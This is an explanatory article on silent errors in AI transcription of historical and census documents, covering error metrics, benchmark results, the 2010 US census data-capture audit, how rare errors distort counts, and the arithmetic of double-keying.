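# How to catch rare silent errors in nearly flawless AI transcription

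## What is a silent transcription error, and how accurate is AI transcription now?

AI transcription uses machine-learning models to turn images of documents into text that a computer can search, sort and count. Archives use it for parish registers and letters, companies for invoices and forms, and historians for almost any handwritten document. Until recently, it required software trained on a particular script, sometimes on one person's handwriting. Vision-language models can now do most of this work. These are general AI models that take an image and an instruction and write an answer. The best-known families are Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

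AI transcription models make few mistakes on a clear page in a familiar language, but the mistakes that remain are hard to find because they are rare and often read as correct text. Census offices, archives and clinical data centres had much the same problem with human typists, and dealt with it by methods such as typing everything twice or checking a random sample. How well those methods work for AI depends on what errors the models make, and how many.

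### Plausible errors and garbled ones

A silent transcription error is a wrong reading that looks plausible and carries no warning. Suppose a ledger has the entry "Paid Mary Holt 375 dollars for seed corn", and a model returns "Paid Mary Holt 315 dollars for seed corn". The sentence is grammatical and the sum is believable, so the reader sees no reason to check it. If the model had returned "3#5 dollars" or "Pa1d Nary Ho1t", the reader would have noticed and gone back to the image of the page.

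Vision-language models are prone to silent errors because they produce text piece by piece, at each step combining the image with what they have learned about which text is likely. A smudged word therefore tends to come out as a likely word. That word is usually right, but this tendency causes errors where the writer put down something unlikely.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, isolated the effect with arithmetic. They assembled handwritten equations from recorded pen strokes, so they knew every written digit, and they made some of the equations false, such as 37 × 9 = 533 (the true product is 333). A model transcribing the whole line may "repair" the equation by writing 333, even though it reads the 5 correctly when asked only about that digit. Because a misreading can also produce the true answer by luck, the researchers used each model's other misreadings to estimate how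 often that would happen. Nine of ten open models repaired false equations more than twice as often as expected from luck, even at the low end of the uncertainty range. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 repairs in 900 readings, against 1.6 expected. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 against 2.9, too few for a firm conclusion.

The model corrected a false sum in roughly one reading in 80 or 90, on material designed to provoke this error, and real account books contain far fewer false sums. But an auditor who checks such a transcription by redoing the arithmetic would pass every line the model had corrected.

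### How to count errors

Scoring a transcription requires a ground truth, the reading that the scorers accept as correct. The character error rate (CER) is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the transcription into the ground truth, divided by the number of characters in the ground truth:

CER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / characters in the true text

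The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words. Mary Holt's entry has 40 characters, counting spaces, and 8 words, so one wrong digit gives a CER of 1/40, or 2.5%, and a WER of 1/8, or 12.5%. The garbled "3#5" gets the same scores as the silent "315", because both measures count wrong characters or words whether or not a reader would notice them.

Extra text can greatly increase the character error rate (CER). In one line of a medieval Arabic manuscript, the scribe had drawn out a pen stroke, and Gemini 3 Flash transcribed the 11-character line as 4,037 characters. According to *ATHAAR* (2026), that line raised the model's CER on the manuscript from 18.9% to 74.3%. But a changed digit on a page of 2,000 characters adds only 0.05 percentage points.

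Many users want only particular facts from a transcription. For them, the natural unit is the field, which is one recorded item such as a surname, an age or an amount. The field error rate is the share of fields with a wrong value. If Mary Holt's entry fills three fields (payee, amount and purpose), one of the three is wrong. The field error rate can be much higher than the CER because a single wrong character makes the whole field wrong. If every character had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an eight-letter surname would contain an error 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would usually be lower, but still well above 1%.

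Scores also depend on which differences the scorer ignores. If the model had also dropped the capitals and written "paid mary holt 315 dollars", it would have got four characters wrong, each in a different word, for a CER of 10% and a WER of 50%. Ignoring capitals would bring the scores back to 2.5% and 12.5%. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which tests models on old natural-history books, publishes results under both a strict rule and a lenient one. Its example is a Latin line from 1708, given in one version that keeps the capitals and the long s (ſ, an old form of the letter) and another that modernises both. The versions differ in 4 of 45 characters, so a model that returned the modernised line would score 0% under the lenient rule and 8.9% under the strict one. The lenient rule is sensible for searching the text, but an editor preparing a faithful edition needs the strict one.

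### Scores from late 2026

The newest scores come from a public benchmark of historical documents that RISE (2026) at the University of Basel maintains and reruns as new models appear. One test uses the pilgrimage accounts of Hans and Peter Rot, a fifteenth-century manuscript in late medieval German. As of 20 November 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon shared the lowest character error rate (CER) on this test, 8.8%. The median across 118 models was 29.6%.

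Those numbers make the models look worse at reading letters than they are. RISE averages the CER over the separate parts of a page, so a folio number of one or two characters counts as much as several hundred characters of main text. The median CER per page was 19% for the main text and 37% for the first note in the margin. Gemini 4 Neon ranked near the bottom because RISE found all its answers on this manuscript empty or cut off, as the model had used up its output allowance on reasoning.

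The test also covers only 12 pages, too few to separate the leading models. Twenty-nine models tie for first place within the margin of error, including Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The test therefore can't show whether a year of progress has made models better at reading this manuscript.

Print is easier to transcribe. In RISE's tests in early October 2026, the best models scored 98 to 99 out of 100 on German advertisements in Fraktur, the old blackletter type. On tasks that require extracting single facts, the best scores were 96.9 for index cards of companies on a British wartime blacklist, 95.5 for the minutes of a mining company and 82.8 for bibliographic entries in a printed book. Each task has its own scoring rule, so subtracting a score from 100 does not give a field error rate. The reference data can also contain mistakes. RISE later corrected page counts, a shelfmark and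 other details in the data for a set of library cards, then rescored every stored answer.

### English handwriting

The most informative measurement for English handwriting dates from November 2025, when the historian Mark Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy tested Gemini 3 Pro on 50 documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The set contained about 10,000 words of letters, minutes, legal papers and journals from Britain and North America. They ran each document ten times and told the model to keep the original spelling, capitals and punctuation. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, Humphries's account of the test on Generative History, reports a strict CER of 1.67% and a strict WER of 4.42%, counting any difference from the ground truth as an error.

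About three quarters of the errors involved capitals, punctuation, formatting, or ambiguous or illegible writing. Without them, the CER falls to 0.69% and the WER to 1.33%, or one wrong word in 75. Humphries also sorted the errors by type. In 61%, the model replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as a standard spelling for a misspelled word. Misread names and numbers made up 6%, and there were no invented passages.

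Humphries has scored other models on the same documents, and Generative History gives the figures for the newer Gemini versions in replies to readers.

| Model | Strict CER | Strict WER | Lenient CER | Lenient WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.30% | 5.59% | 0.85% | 1.91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.99% | 6.92% | 1.28% | 2.58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
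| OpenAI's model of November 2025 | 16.81% | 23.51% | 11.9% | 16.09% |

Google has since shut down Gemini 3 Pro, and its successor does slightly worse. According to Humphries, this is because the companies do not tune their models for historical handwriting, so a change made for another purpose can make them less accurate at transcribing it. A project that has measured its error rate cannot assume that the rate will stay the same after the next model update.

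The improvement is plain over a longer span. Humphries reports that about eighteen months before the test, Gemini 1.5 still got roughly one word in five wrong. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), a paper on archival documents, cites a 2024 result of 5–7% CER for English manuscripts from the same two centuries.

Human transcription services guarantee a CER of 1% on legible text, according to Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a follow-up that compares three models' output. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate is above 1% under the strict rule and below it under the lenient one. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the guarantee covers legible text and the test documents include damaged pages. Humphries also cites a 1980s study of typists copying typewritten originals, in which experienced typists averaged a CER of 0.95% and novices 3.2%. The word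 "solved" in Humphries's title is therefore defensible for this material if it means as good as a competent professional. In *Gemini as Transcriber?*, a documentary editor who also tried the model reaches a similar verdict ("Really good").

### Other languages, scripts and layouts

Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026) dispute in *METATR* that text recognition is solved in general. They collected 453 images in 29 languages, many of them whole pages with columns or marginal notes, and gave the general-purpose models one plain instruction to extract the text. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, with a CER of 17.6% on print and 28.5% on handwriting. Its results varied widely, with a CER of 1.1% on Czech print, 4.3% on 20 pages of English manuscripts, 33.9% on German and 73.1% on Chinese. The researchers converted all text to lower case before scoring, so differences in capitalization don't account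 for any of these errors.

Layout errors explain some of the high character error rates (CER). A model that reads every word correctly but puts the columns in the wrong order gets a very high CER, because the scorer compares the page as one long string. CER therefore overstates how many letters the model misread on such pages, but the wrong order is still a problem for a user who needs the text in sequence.

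*CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the earlier and larger survey of this kind, drew on 155 historical collections. It scores similarity as 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text, so higher is better. Mary Holt's entry, with its one wrong digit, would score 97.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model at the time, averaged 80.9% on print and 63.6% on handwriting. A small model the team trained on its own collection, also called CHURRO, reached 82.3% and 70.1%. On handwriting, Gemini scored 88.0% for Italian, 80.0% for English, 24.6% for Khmer and 15.8% for Sanskrit.

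Semnani and colleagues also examined the errors. One transcription changed "Birgittiner", the name of a religious order, to "Bisittiner", which a German reader would notice. It also changed the name "Suso" to "Süss", an ordinary German surname that would arouse no suspicion. A small open model made a more serious error when it could not read an eighteenth-century Dutch letter and wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). The team examined 50 of that model's outputs and found major inventions of this sort in 36 percent of them. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) discusses the same failure in Uruguayan archives. The human reference text was also faulty on 2 of the 50 pages, where it left out part of the page.

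Transkribus, a widely used platform for transcribing historical handwriting, is a specialised alternative. Its maker reports CERs of 11.5% for English, 7.2% for Dutch and 8.6% for German with its general model, Text Titan I ter. The maker ran this test on documents it chose itself, so the figures can't show whether Transkribus is more accurate than Gemini. Humphries puts its CER on English at about 8% without extra training and about 3% after the user has supplied dozens of sample pages.

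So a published error rate is a poor guide to how accurate a model will be on a new collection. Someone with a box of Portuguese court records will learn more from transcribing ten pages by hand and scoring a model against them than from any of the averages above.

### Finding errors, certifying a batch, correcting a statistic

People check transcriptions for different purposes, and a method that works for one purpose can be useless for another. For example, a model might misread 100 of the 10,000 amounts in a ledger.

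A descendant who wants to know what Mary Holt received needs someone to find and correct the wrong amounts, especially hers. A 1% error rate across the whole ledger doesn't help them if her entry is one of the 100 that are wrong.

An archive deciding whether to publish the ledger needs to know whether the error rate across the whole batch is low enough. Staff can compare a random sample of 300 amounts with the page images. They will find about three errors, which lets them estimate the rate with a margin of uncertainty. The other 97 or so errors remain in the transcription, and nobody knows which amounts are wrong.

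An economic historian who cares only about the total spent can use the same 300 checked amounts to help correct it. If the true amounts are on average 2 dollars higher than the transcribed ones, the historian adds 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 dollars to the transcribed total without changing the individual entries. With only three errors in the sample, that correction would be very rough.

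## When does a high average accuracy hide errors that matter?

Projects that want to correct entries, certify a batch or adjust a total usually start from the average accuracy, which can be correct but misleading. A small error rate per character can mean an error on nearly every page. The errors may also be concentrated in one kind of field, on a few pages or in people's names. And for some uses of the data, such as counting a rare occupation, a small error rate can produce a large mistake.

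### From characters to pages

Suppose a model transcribes a parish register with a character error rate (CER) of 0.1%, or one wrong character in a thousand. That is about a seventh of the lenient rate that Humphries measured for Gemini 3 Pro. If the errors are independent, as in the earlier example of the eight-letter surname, a 12-letter name contains an error 1 − 0.999¹² = 1.2% of the time. If a record consists of eight such names and a page of 40 records, the chance rises quickly:

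| Unit | Characters | Chance of an error, if errors are independent | Chance of an error, if they come four to a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 12 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Record | 96 | 9% | 2.4% |
| Page | 3,840 | 98% | 62% |

The same calculation can also give the error rate needed to reach a target. For 99% of records to be entirely correct, the model could get at most about one character in 9,500 wrong. For 99% of pages, the limit is about one in 380,000.

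The table's last column shows how much lower the figures are when errors cluster, as they do when a model can't make out a name and gets several of its letters wrong.

Errors are harder to catch when they cluster by page. If the register still has a CER of 0.1% but all the errors fall on one page in twenty, those pages have a CER of 2% and more than a fifth of their names are wrong. Someone who checks ten pages at random has a 60% chance of missing every bad page and concluding that the transcription is flawless.

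### Pockets of error in the 2010 US census

Errors can also cluster in a particular kind of entry. The 2010 US census is a good example because the Census Bureau paid for an independent audit while its contractors were turning 164 million paper forms, with more than 3 billion check-box fields, into data. The main system, the Decennial Response Integration System (DRIS), read check marks and handwriting by machine and sent the entries it could not read confidently to human typists, called keyers.

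The Bureau hired other companies to check the results. One of them, ADI, built a second data capture system called Production Data Quality (PDQ), which Paxton, Spiwak and colleagues describe in *Testing Production Data Capture Quality*. From March to September 2010, PDQ took in a random sample of 865,000 forms, about one in 190, covering more than 50 form types.

To score DRIS, the auditors first had to establish what each form said. PDQ read the sampled images with different recognition software from that used in DRIS, and human analysts filled in the fields where PDQ's reading was doubtful. PDQ then compared the result with the DRIS data, character by character. It treated matching readings as true without further human work, and an analyst settled each mismatch by looking at the image. Two shifts of ten analysts handled the whole sample.

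DRIS passed easily. For handwritten words the scoring rule forgave small spelling differences, so a strict count would have given somewhat lower figures.

| Type of entry | Required accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting read by machine | 99.0% | 99.56% |
| Handwriting typed by keyers | 97.0% | 98.61% |
| Check-boxes | 99.8% | 99.98% |

An error rate of 0.02% over 3 billion check-boxes means 600,000 errors. If they had been spread evenly over every question and every kind of household, they would hardly have affected any published figure. But early in the operation, the Census Bureau became worried about answers in which a person seemed to have ticked more than one race. The auditors examined forms that people had filled in themselves and on which DRIS had recorded several marks in a race field. They found that 18.66% of these fields were wrong, more than 900 times the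 error rate for check-boxes over the whole operation.

The boxes were so close together that the tail of one tick could run into the next box. Some people used one kind of mark for boxes that applied to them and another for boxes that did not. Others wrote implausible answers, apparently as a protest. Software can detect every mark on such forms correctly and still record the wrong answer. The rules that DRIS applied to such answers made the problem worse.

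The Bureau changed the rules and had the affected forms processed again. Coon, Osborne and Muenzer (2012), in *2010 Census Decennial Response Integration System Paper Questionnaire Data Capture Assessment Report*, give the full count of reprocessed forms:

| Reason for reprocessing | Forms |
|---|---|
| Several marks in one question, with or without notes outside the boxes | 1,464,175 |
| Notes outside the boxes only | 1,298,638 |
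| Middle initials on the Puerto Rico form | 443,666 |
| Middle initials on an experimental form | 159,651 |
| Total | 3,366,130 |

On the forms with several marks, corrections changed about 16% of race answers and 34% of Hispanic-origin answers from several marks to one. On the forms with notes outside the boxes, they reduced the number of people by 11%, mainly by removing dead or duplicate people. According to Coon and colleagues, none of these problems had threatened the overall accuracy that the contract required. A manager who watched only the contract figures would have had no reason to act.

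Reprocessing the multiple marks cost more than $1.15 million, plus about $88,000 for Census Bureau experts on site and other expenses that nobody could separate out. The whole paper operation cost about $474 million. Wider spacing between the boxes would have prevented many of the stray marks and avoided much of the reprocessing cost. The new answers were also open to dispute, because keyers had to judge what a person had meant instead of typing what they saw, and the experts who guided them sometimes struggled to give consistent advice.

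Errors were also concentrated in erased fields. Interviewers visited households that had not returned a form, wrote the answers in pencil, and erased them when they learned something new. On these forms, Paxton and colleagues found that erased fields made up about 1% of fields but roughly a quarter of errors, so an erased field was about 33 times as likely to be wrong as any other. The people described in those fields lived in households that had already been difficult to count, so they were not a random sample of the population.

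To fix this, keyers had to look around the form before deciding whether a faint mark was light handwriting or the remains of an erasure. Colour scans made this possible, whereas the two had been almost indistinguishable in the black-and-white scans of the 2000 census. In December 2009 the contractor had also suggested a simpler solution, that interviewers cross out old answers instead of erasing them, but the Bureau had already printed and distributed the instructions, and interviewers went on erasing.

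The auditors also found smaller clusters of errors. On some Puerto Rico forms, a misaligned image made the software read the printed borders of boxes as ticks. Elsewhere, it read the refusal "N/A" as the answer "NIA". AI models make silent errors like this one, which is easy to miss because Nia is also a name.

To find such pockets, analysts used a display that split the error rate by form type, then by field, then by the person's position on the form. In one demonstration with made-up figures, birth details have an error rate of 0.89%, within the 1% limit, but the day of birth of the third person listed is wrong in 9 of 520 cases, or 1.73%. That gap could be due to chance. If the true rate were 0.89% everywhere, about one group in twenty of this size would still show nine or more errors, so an analyst who looks at hundreds of groups will find many that look bad. The 18.66% for multiple race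 marks is far too high to be chance. To tell whether a smaller difference is real, an analyst needs to take a larger sample of the suspect group or check the images to see whether the errors share a cause.

The audit's builders estimated that it needed about 1/28 of the keying of the usual method, in which two people type every field and a further check settles their differences, and that the resulting ground truth contained six to ten times fewer errors. The saving is plausible because people looked only at doubtful fields and disagreements, which were a small minority. But the figures come from a thesis by one of the system's developers, and the 28-fold saving counts only keying, not the work of building a second capture system. The method also accepts a wrong reading as true whenever both systems produce it.

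An archive can copy the most useful part of this audit without building anything, by reporting its AI transcription's error rate separately for crossed-out amounts, marginal notes or entries in a second handwriting instead of for the whole batch. However, someone has to think of the right groups. The census auditors found the group with the highest error rate after the Bureau asked them about people with several races. Splitting the results only by form and question would have diluted that group's errors among millions of easy answers.

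### A few very bad pages

Average error rates per page can mislead in both directions. *When Low CER is Not Enough* covers 175 pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973–1985, mostly typewritten reports scanned from microfilm in pure black and white. The archive is sensitive, so the researchers tested only models they could run on their own machines. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 was the most accurate of these on the typical page. In its reasoning mode, where it works through the task before answering, its median CER was 1.72%, but its mean CER was 11.17%.

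| System | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | 2.01% | 9.19% |
| Surya-OCR, a specialised vision-language model | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR, conventional text recognition | 5.74% | 10.23% |

Qwen's reasoning mode is more than three times as accurate as DocTR by the median but slightly less accurate by the mean. The difference comes from pages on which Qwen failed badly, but the two averages can't show how many there were. If Qwen's ordinary pages had a CER of 1.72%, losing 17 of the archive's 175 pages, about a tenth, to blank transcriptions would raise the mean to about 11%. Losing a single page would raise it as much if the model got stuck and added repeated text nearly 17 times as long as the page itself.

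In the study, some models left out the beginning, middle or end of a page, while others began correctly and then repeated themselves endlessly, often when they reached a long row of dots. Such failures sharply raise the mean error rate but are fairly easy to find, because the transcription is much shorter or longer than expected for the page. A project can sort its output by length and inspect the extremes. A length check can't find the errors on the good pages, so the low median is less reassuring than it looks.

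Printed books show the same spread between pages. In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, Levchenko (2025) tested twelve models on 1,029 pages from Russian books of the later eighteenth century. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a mean CER of 3.36%, but its rate on individual documents ranged from 0.14% to 20.95%. The open model Qwen 2.5 VL averaged 5.81% and reached 86.86% on its worst document. The weaker models tended to do worst on pages with many lines or a complicated layout.

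On difficult manuscripts, even the better transcriptions can be unusable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, gave Gemini 3 Pro twenty court cases from the thirteenth to fifteenth centuries, written in heavily abbreviated Latin. Three of its transcriptions were usable, which they defined as having a word error rate (WER) below 30%. On nine cases it invented lines that were not in the manuscript, on two it returned nothing, and on the other six its WER ranged from 32% to 94%. A much smaller model that the team had trained on about 3,600 lines of similar records had a WER between 9% and 37% on all twenty.

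The team may have encouraged some of the inventions by telling Gemini to take its best guess whenever it was unsure. But the results also varied when the researchers gave it the same case again. A scholar who tried Gemini on one of the three good cases and then relied on it for the rest would have been badly misled.

### Errors that change the meaning

A typewritten page of 2,000 characters mentions a prisoner called Pedro Silva. If a model's only error is to write "Pedro Sosa", the scorer counts three edits, for a CER of 0.15%. Three missing commas would get the same score, but the wrong name matters far more to the prisoner's family or to a court.

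In the Uruguayan study, models made substitutions of this kind, replacing the names of people and countries with others in sentences that still read naturally. In most of the examples the image was clearly legible, so a better scan would not have solved the problem. Models also sometimes added people who were not on the page to lists of names, although the instructions told them not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages. Where a patch of the page contained nothing readable, most of the models compared still wrote plausible words, which differed from model to model.

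The researchers chose these examples by hand and did not count how often each error occurred. The examples show that a transcription with a low CER can still contain false names, but not whether one appears every hundred pages or every ten thousand. People who need accurate names have to measure this on their own transcriptions, by scoring names separately from the rest of the text.

*Lighthouse*, a digital assistant for civil rights archives, kept its old machine transcripts even though they were full of errors. It draws on 19,504 documents, many of them handwritten. New transcripts from AI models were fluent and broadly accurate, but less reliable on the names of people, organisations and places. According to *Lighthouse* (2026), it is better to lose information in such a collection than to make it up. The choice makes sense for an assistant that answers factual questions, because a wrong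 name leads to a false answer, while a garbled one leads to no answer. For someone searching the archive by topic, the fluent transcripts might well be more useful.

Models can also make a text look older than it is. The Russian books in Levchenko's test used the simplified type introduced by Peter the Great, which lacked several letters of the older Church Slavonic alphabet. Several models added those letters to their transcriptions. GPT-4o did so in 59% of files, while Claude 3.7 and Qwen 2.5 rarely did. Levchenko suggests that the models associate archaic letters with old text in general, without distinguishing one period from another, but this is a guess, since nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data.

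Someone reading for the story would barely notice a few extra archaic letters, but a linguist studying when printers stopped using those letters would find false evidence throughout the collection. The general CER also understates how often the models get letters particular to the period wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a CER of 3.36% but got 9.83% of those letters wrong. For Gemini 2.0, the figures were 6.14% and 32%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make different errors.

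Asking a language model to correct a transcription can reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues transcribed the medieval cases with their own model, then asked Gemini 3 Pro to correct the output without the image. The word error rate across the test set fell from 17.8% to 11.9%. They then examined four lines from another case and sorted the errors by their effect on a reader. Some words were misspelled but understandable, some were nonsense, and others were wrong but fitted the context.

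| Errors in four lines | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled or nonsensical | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong but plausible | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

In one place Gemini changed "ea" to "eam", although the first model had read the word correctly and the manuscript is especially clear there. Four lines are far too few to establish a rate. A corrector that can't see the page can only choose words by how plausible they are. When it replaces a nonsense word with a plausible but wrong one, it removes the sign that would have sent the reader back to the image. Zhang and colleagues advise users to keep the uncorrected version beside the corrected one.

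Levchenko had worse results, with correction from the text alone consistently adding errors to the Russian transcriptions. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) also distinguishes correcting a transcript from rewriting it, and says that a model alters the source when it silently modernises words or adds plausible ones.

### Rare categories

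Errors that are harmless individually can still distort a count. Suppose a census lists a million people, of whom 1,000 are miners. A model transcribes every miner's occupation correctly, but it also reads 0.2% of the other 999,000 people as miners, perhaps because some clerks wrote "minor" for a child. This adds 1,998 false miners. Although the transcription is 99.8% accurate, two in three of the people it lists as miners are not miners.

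In general, let p be the true share of miners, s the share of miners whom the model lists correctly, and f the share of everyone else whom it lists as miners. Then

share of listed miners who are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

With s at 100% and f at 0.2%, the result depends entirely on how rare miners are:

| True miners per million people | Listed as miners | Share of the list that is false |
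|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 101,800 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 11,980 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2,998 | 67% |
| 100 | 2,100 | 95% |

In the example, all the errors land in one category. If the same 0.2% of people were instead scattered over 200 occupations, each occupation would gain about ten false members, and the list of 1,000 miners would be nearly right. The danger therefore comes from systematically confusing something common with something rare.

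This happened in the 2010 US census. The published tables showed 901,997 households of same-sex couples, 52% more than the Census Bureau's large annual survey had estimated for the same year. In *Estimating the size of a small population* (2011), the Bureau's director recounts that analysts suspected the form interviewers used for households that did not reply by post. If interviewers had marked the wrong sex for some people, the recorded sex should sometimes clash with the first name. The analysts checked the records and found such cases.

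O'Connell and Feliz (2011), in *Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census*, used this observation to estimate how many couples were wrongly recorded as same-sex. For each state, they calculated how often the census recorded people with a given first name as male. They treated a "male" partner as an error if at most 5% of people with that name were recorded as male, and applied the same rule in reverse to women. By this rule, 9,351 of the 31,763 couples recorded as male in Texas (29%) included at least one partner with a woman's name. Nationally, 28% of the couples recorded as same-sex were probably opposite-sex, which left 646,464 same-sex couples.

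The errors were rare among the couples who caused them. About 3 in every 1,000 opposite-sex couples became same-sex couples in the data from postal forms, and about 10 in 1,000 in the data from interviewers' forms. The difference between married and unmarried couples shows how much the size of the larger group matters:

| | Opposite-sex households | Share of listed same-sex couples that were false |
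|---|---|---|
| Married | 56.5 million | 62% |
| Unmarried | 6.8 million | 7% |

Married and unmarried opposite-sex couples were wrongly recorded as same-sex at similar rates, if anything slightly higher for the unmarried. But there were eight times as many married couples to misrecord, and far fewer genuine same-sex spouses than same-sex unmarried partners, so errors made up a much larger share of the recorded same-sex spouses.

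Comparing the data with the forms might not have revealed many of these errors. O'Connell and Feliz could not separate wrong ticks on the paper from wrong readings by the scanner. But the audit found a check-box error rate of about 0.03% on interviewers' forms, while about 1% of the opposite-sex couples on those forms had a wrongly recorded sex. Unless the scanner misread the question about sex unusually often, most of the wrong ticks were already on the paper, and the audit would have scored them as correct. The name test worked because it compared two facts about the same person, and it can catch an error whether a clerk, an interviewer or an AI model made it.

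### Gross error, net error and false change

Many errors don't show up in published tables because they cancel out. In *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, Lyberg (1986) distinguishes gross error, which counts every item in the wrong category, from net error, which is what remains in the totals after opposite mistakes offset each other.

If a village has 500 farmers and 500 labourers, and a model misreads 4% of each group as the other, 40 people are in the wrong category and the gross error is 4%. But the 20 farmers recorded as labourers offset the 20 labourers recorded as farmers, so the net error is zero and a historian who needs only the totals has nothing to correct.

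Errors cancel only if the same number of people are moved in each direction, and equal error rates don't ensure this when the groups differ in size. In a village of 900 farmers and 100 labourers, the same 4% error rate lists 36 farmers as labourers and only 4 labourers as farmers, so the transcription shows 132 labourers, nearly a third too many. In the example of the miners, the errors can't cancel, because 1,998 real miners would have to be listed under other occupations to offset the false ones, and there are only 1,000.

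In amounts of money, too, misread digits may raise some sums and lower others, and over thousands of entries the differences can mostly cancel out. But a missing decimal point always raises the sum. Reading $3.75 as $375 adds $371.25, and it would take about six errors like Mary Holt's, each $60 too low, to offset that.

In Lyberg's experience, clerks' errors in assigning occupations and industries usually did little harm to overall tables, even though error rates of 10–20% were not uncommon. This is a fair argument against checking everything, as long as people use the data only for those tables. But statistical offices keep their files, and someone may later want to study a smaller group or particular individuals.

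Lyberg gives the example of a study of lung disease that uses census records to find miners, stone-cutters and house-painters. Some of the people on the list turn out to have other jobs, and removing them costs time and money. The greater problem is that many people who do have these jobs are recorded under the wrong occupation, where the researchers will not look for them. The study would miss them even if the totals were perfect. Anyone who searches an AI transcription for an ancestor has the same problem.

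Measuring change can require even greater accuracy, because an error in either of two records can look like a change. Lyberg reports an early Swedish study of a labour force survey that recorded people's occupations over time. Only 40% of the recorded moves between major occupation groups were real, and the rest came from coding errors.

| Level of detail | Real share of recorded occupation changes | Real share of recorded industry changes |
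|---|---|---|
| Major groups | 40% | 46% |
| Finer groups | 30% | 34% |

A modest error rate can produce such a result. Suppose 5% of people actually move to another occupation group, and clerks independently put 4% of people in the wrong group each time. Of the 95% who stay, 7.8% have at least one wrong record, which creates false moves for about 7.4% of the population. The data then show about 12.4% of people moving, and only 40% of those moves are real. These rates are invented to show the arithmetic, and the survey's may have been different. But someone who checked either year alone would see 96% accuracy and, if the errors cancelled, correct totals.

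The Swedish clerks were interpreting job descriptions, which is harder than copying words, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of AI transcription. The same arithmetic applies, except that two clerks may well make different mistakes, while one model may misread a family's unusual surname the same way in the censuses of 1881 and 1891. The two errors then match, and no false change appears. Matching errors are less likely if the project switches to a newer model between transcribing the two censuses. If only one model misreads the surname, the family will appear to have moved away.

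## How does double-keying catch errors, and what does it miss?

In double-keying, two people transcribe the same page independently, and software finds the places where their versions differ. This catches errors because two people usually make their mistakes in different places. If one typist enters 375 dollars for Mary Holt and the other enters 315, someone has to check the image, so the method can catch a silent error even when both sums are believable. It fails when both people make the same mistake.

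### From two blind readings to one record

The Missouri State Archives has volunteers index its death certificates online. John Dougan of the archives describes the procedure in a talk with Ben Brumfield, who runs the transcription platform FromThePage:

1. Two volunteers look at the same certificate and each fill in a form, without seeing the other's entries.
2. Software compares the forms. If they match, the record goes into the database.
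3. If they differ, a third volunteer types the certificate again. If this version matches either of the first two, it becomes the final record.
4. If the third version matches neither, a member of staff chooses one of the three or types a new one.

The last two steps are arbitration. Many projects use a shorter form, in which a single arbitrator decides at once from the image and both readings. In *Experiment zu double keying*, the German genealogical society CompGen tested a longer form, in which volunteers re-enter a disputed item until a majority agrees on it.

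The typists need to follow the same written rules, or the software will flag differences that have nothing to do with how they read the text. If one keeps the capitals in Mary Holt's entry and the other drops them, an arbitrator has to resolve a difference in style.

In Missouri, about 65% of certificates pass the first comparison and about 15% reach the staff. A certificate fails if the two volunteers differ on any one of its 21 fields. If differences are independent across fields, the volunteers disagree on about 2% of fields.

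### What escapes the comparison

Suppose two typists make errors independently, at rates a and b. Both will be wrong on a share a × b of the fields. The comparison still reveals the problem unless they have typed the same wrong reading. If s is the share of these double errors that are identical, then

share of fields with an undetected shared error = a × b × s

If one typist gets 2% of the ledger's 10,000 amounts wrong and the other gets 3% wrong, both are wrong on an average of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 6 amounts. If they type the same wrong amount in a tenth of those cases, the comparison misses only 0.6 errors on average.

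The software also reports about 493 mismatches. In 488 of them one typist is right, and in the other five or so both are wrong in different ways. An arbitrator who decides 2% of these cases wrongly leaves about ten errors in the ledger, roughly sixteen times as many as the comparison missed. It makes sense to let arbitrators type a new reading, as Missouri does, because if they could only choose between the two readings, the five or so amounts that both typists got wrong would stay wrong too.

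The final error rate is about 0.1%, compared with 2% for the better typist alone. The arbitrator's errors are also easier to find than shared errors, because they are all among 493 known amounts, which a second arbitrator could recheck. A shared error could be anywhere in the other 9,507.

This calculation assumes that the typists err independently, but an amount that is hard for one to read is usually hard for the other. Suppose each makes the same number of errors as before, but all of them fall on the 1,000 least legible amounts. Their error rates on those amounts are then 20% and 30%, and they are both wrong 60 times instead of 6. In general, if all the errors fall within a share h of the fields, the number of undetected errors is multiplied by 1/h. Hard amounts may also raise s, since both typists may read a 7 with a faded crossbar as a 1.

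| Where the errors fall | Identical share of double errors | Shared errors missed | Arbitrator's errors | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 10,000 amounts | 10% | 0.6 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| On the 1,000 hardest | 10% | 6 | 8.7 | 14.7 |
| On the 1,000 hardest | 50% | 30 | 8.2 | 38.2 |

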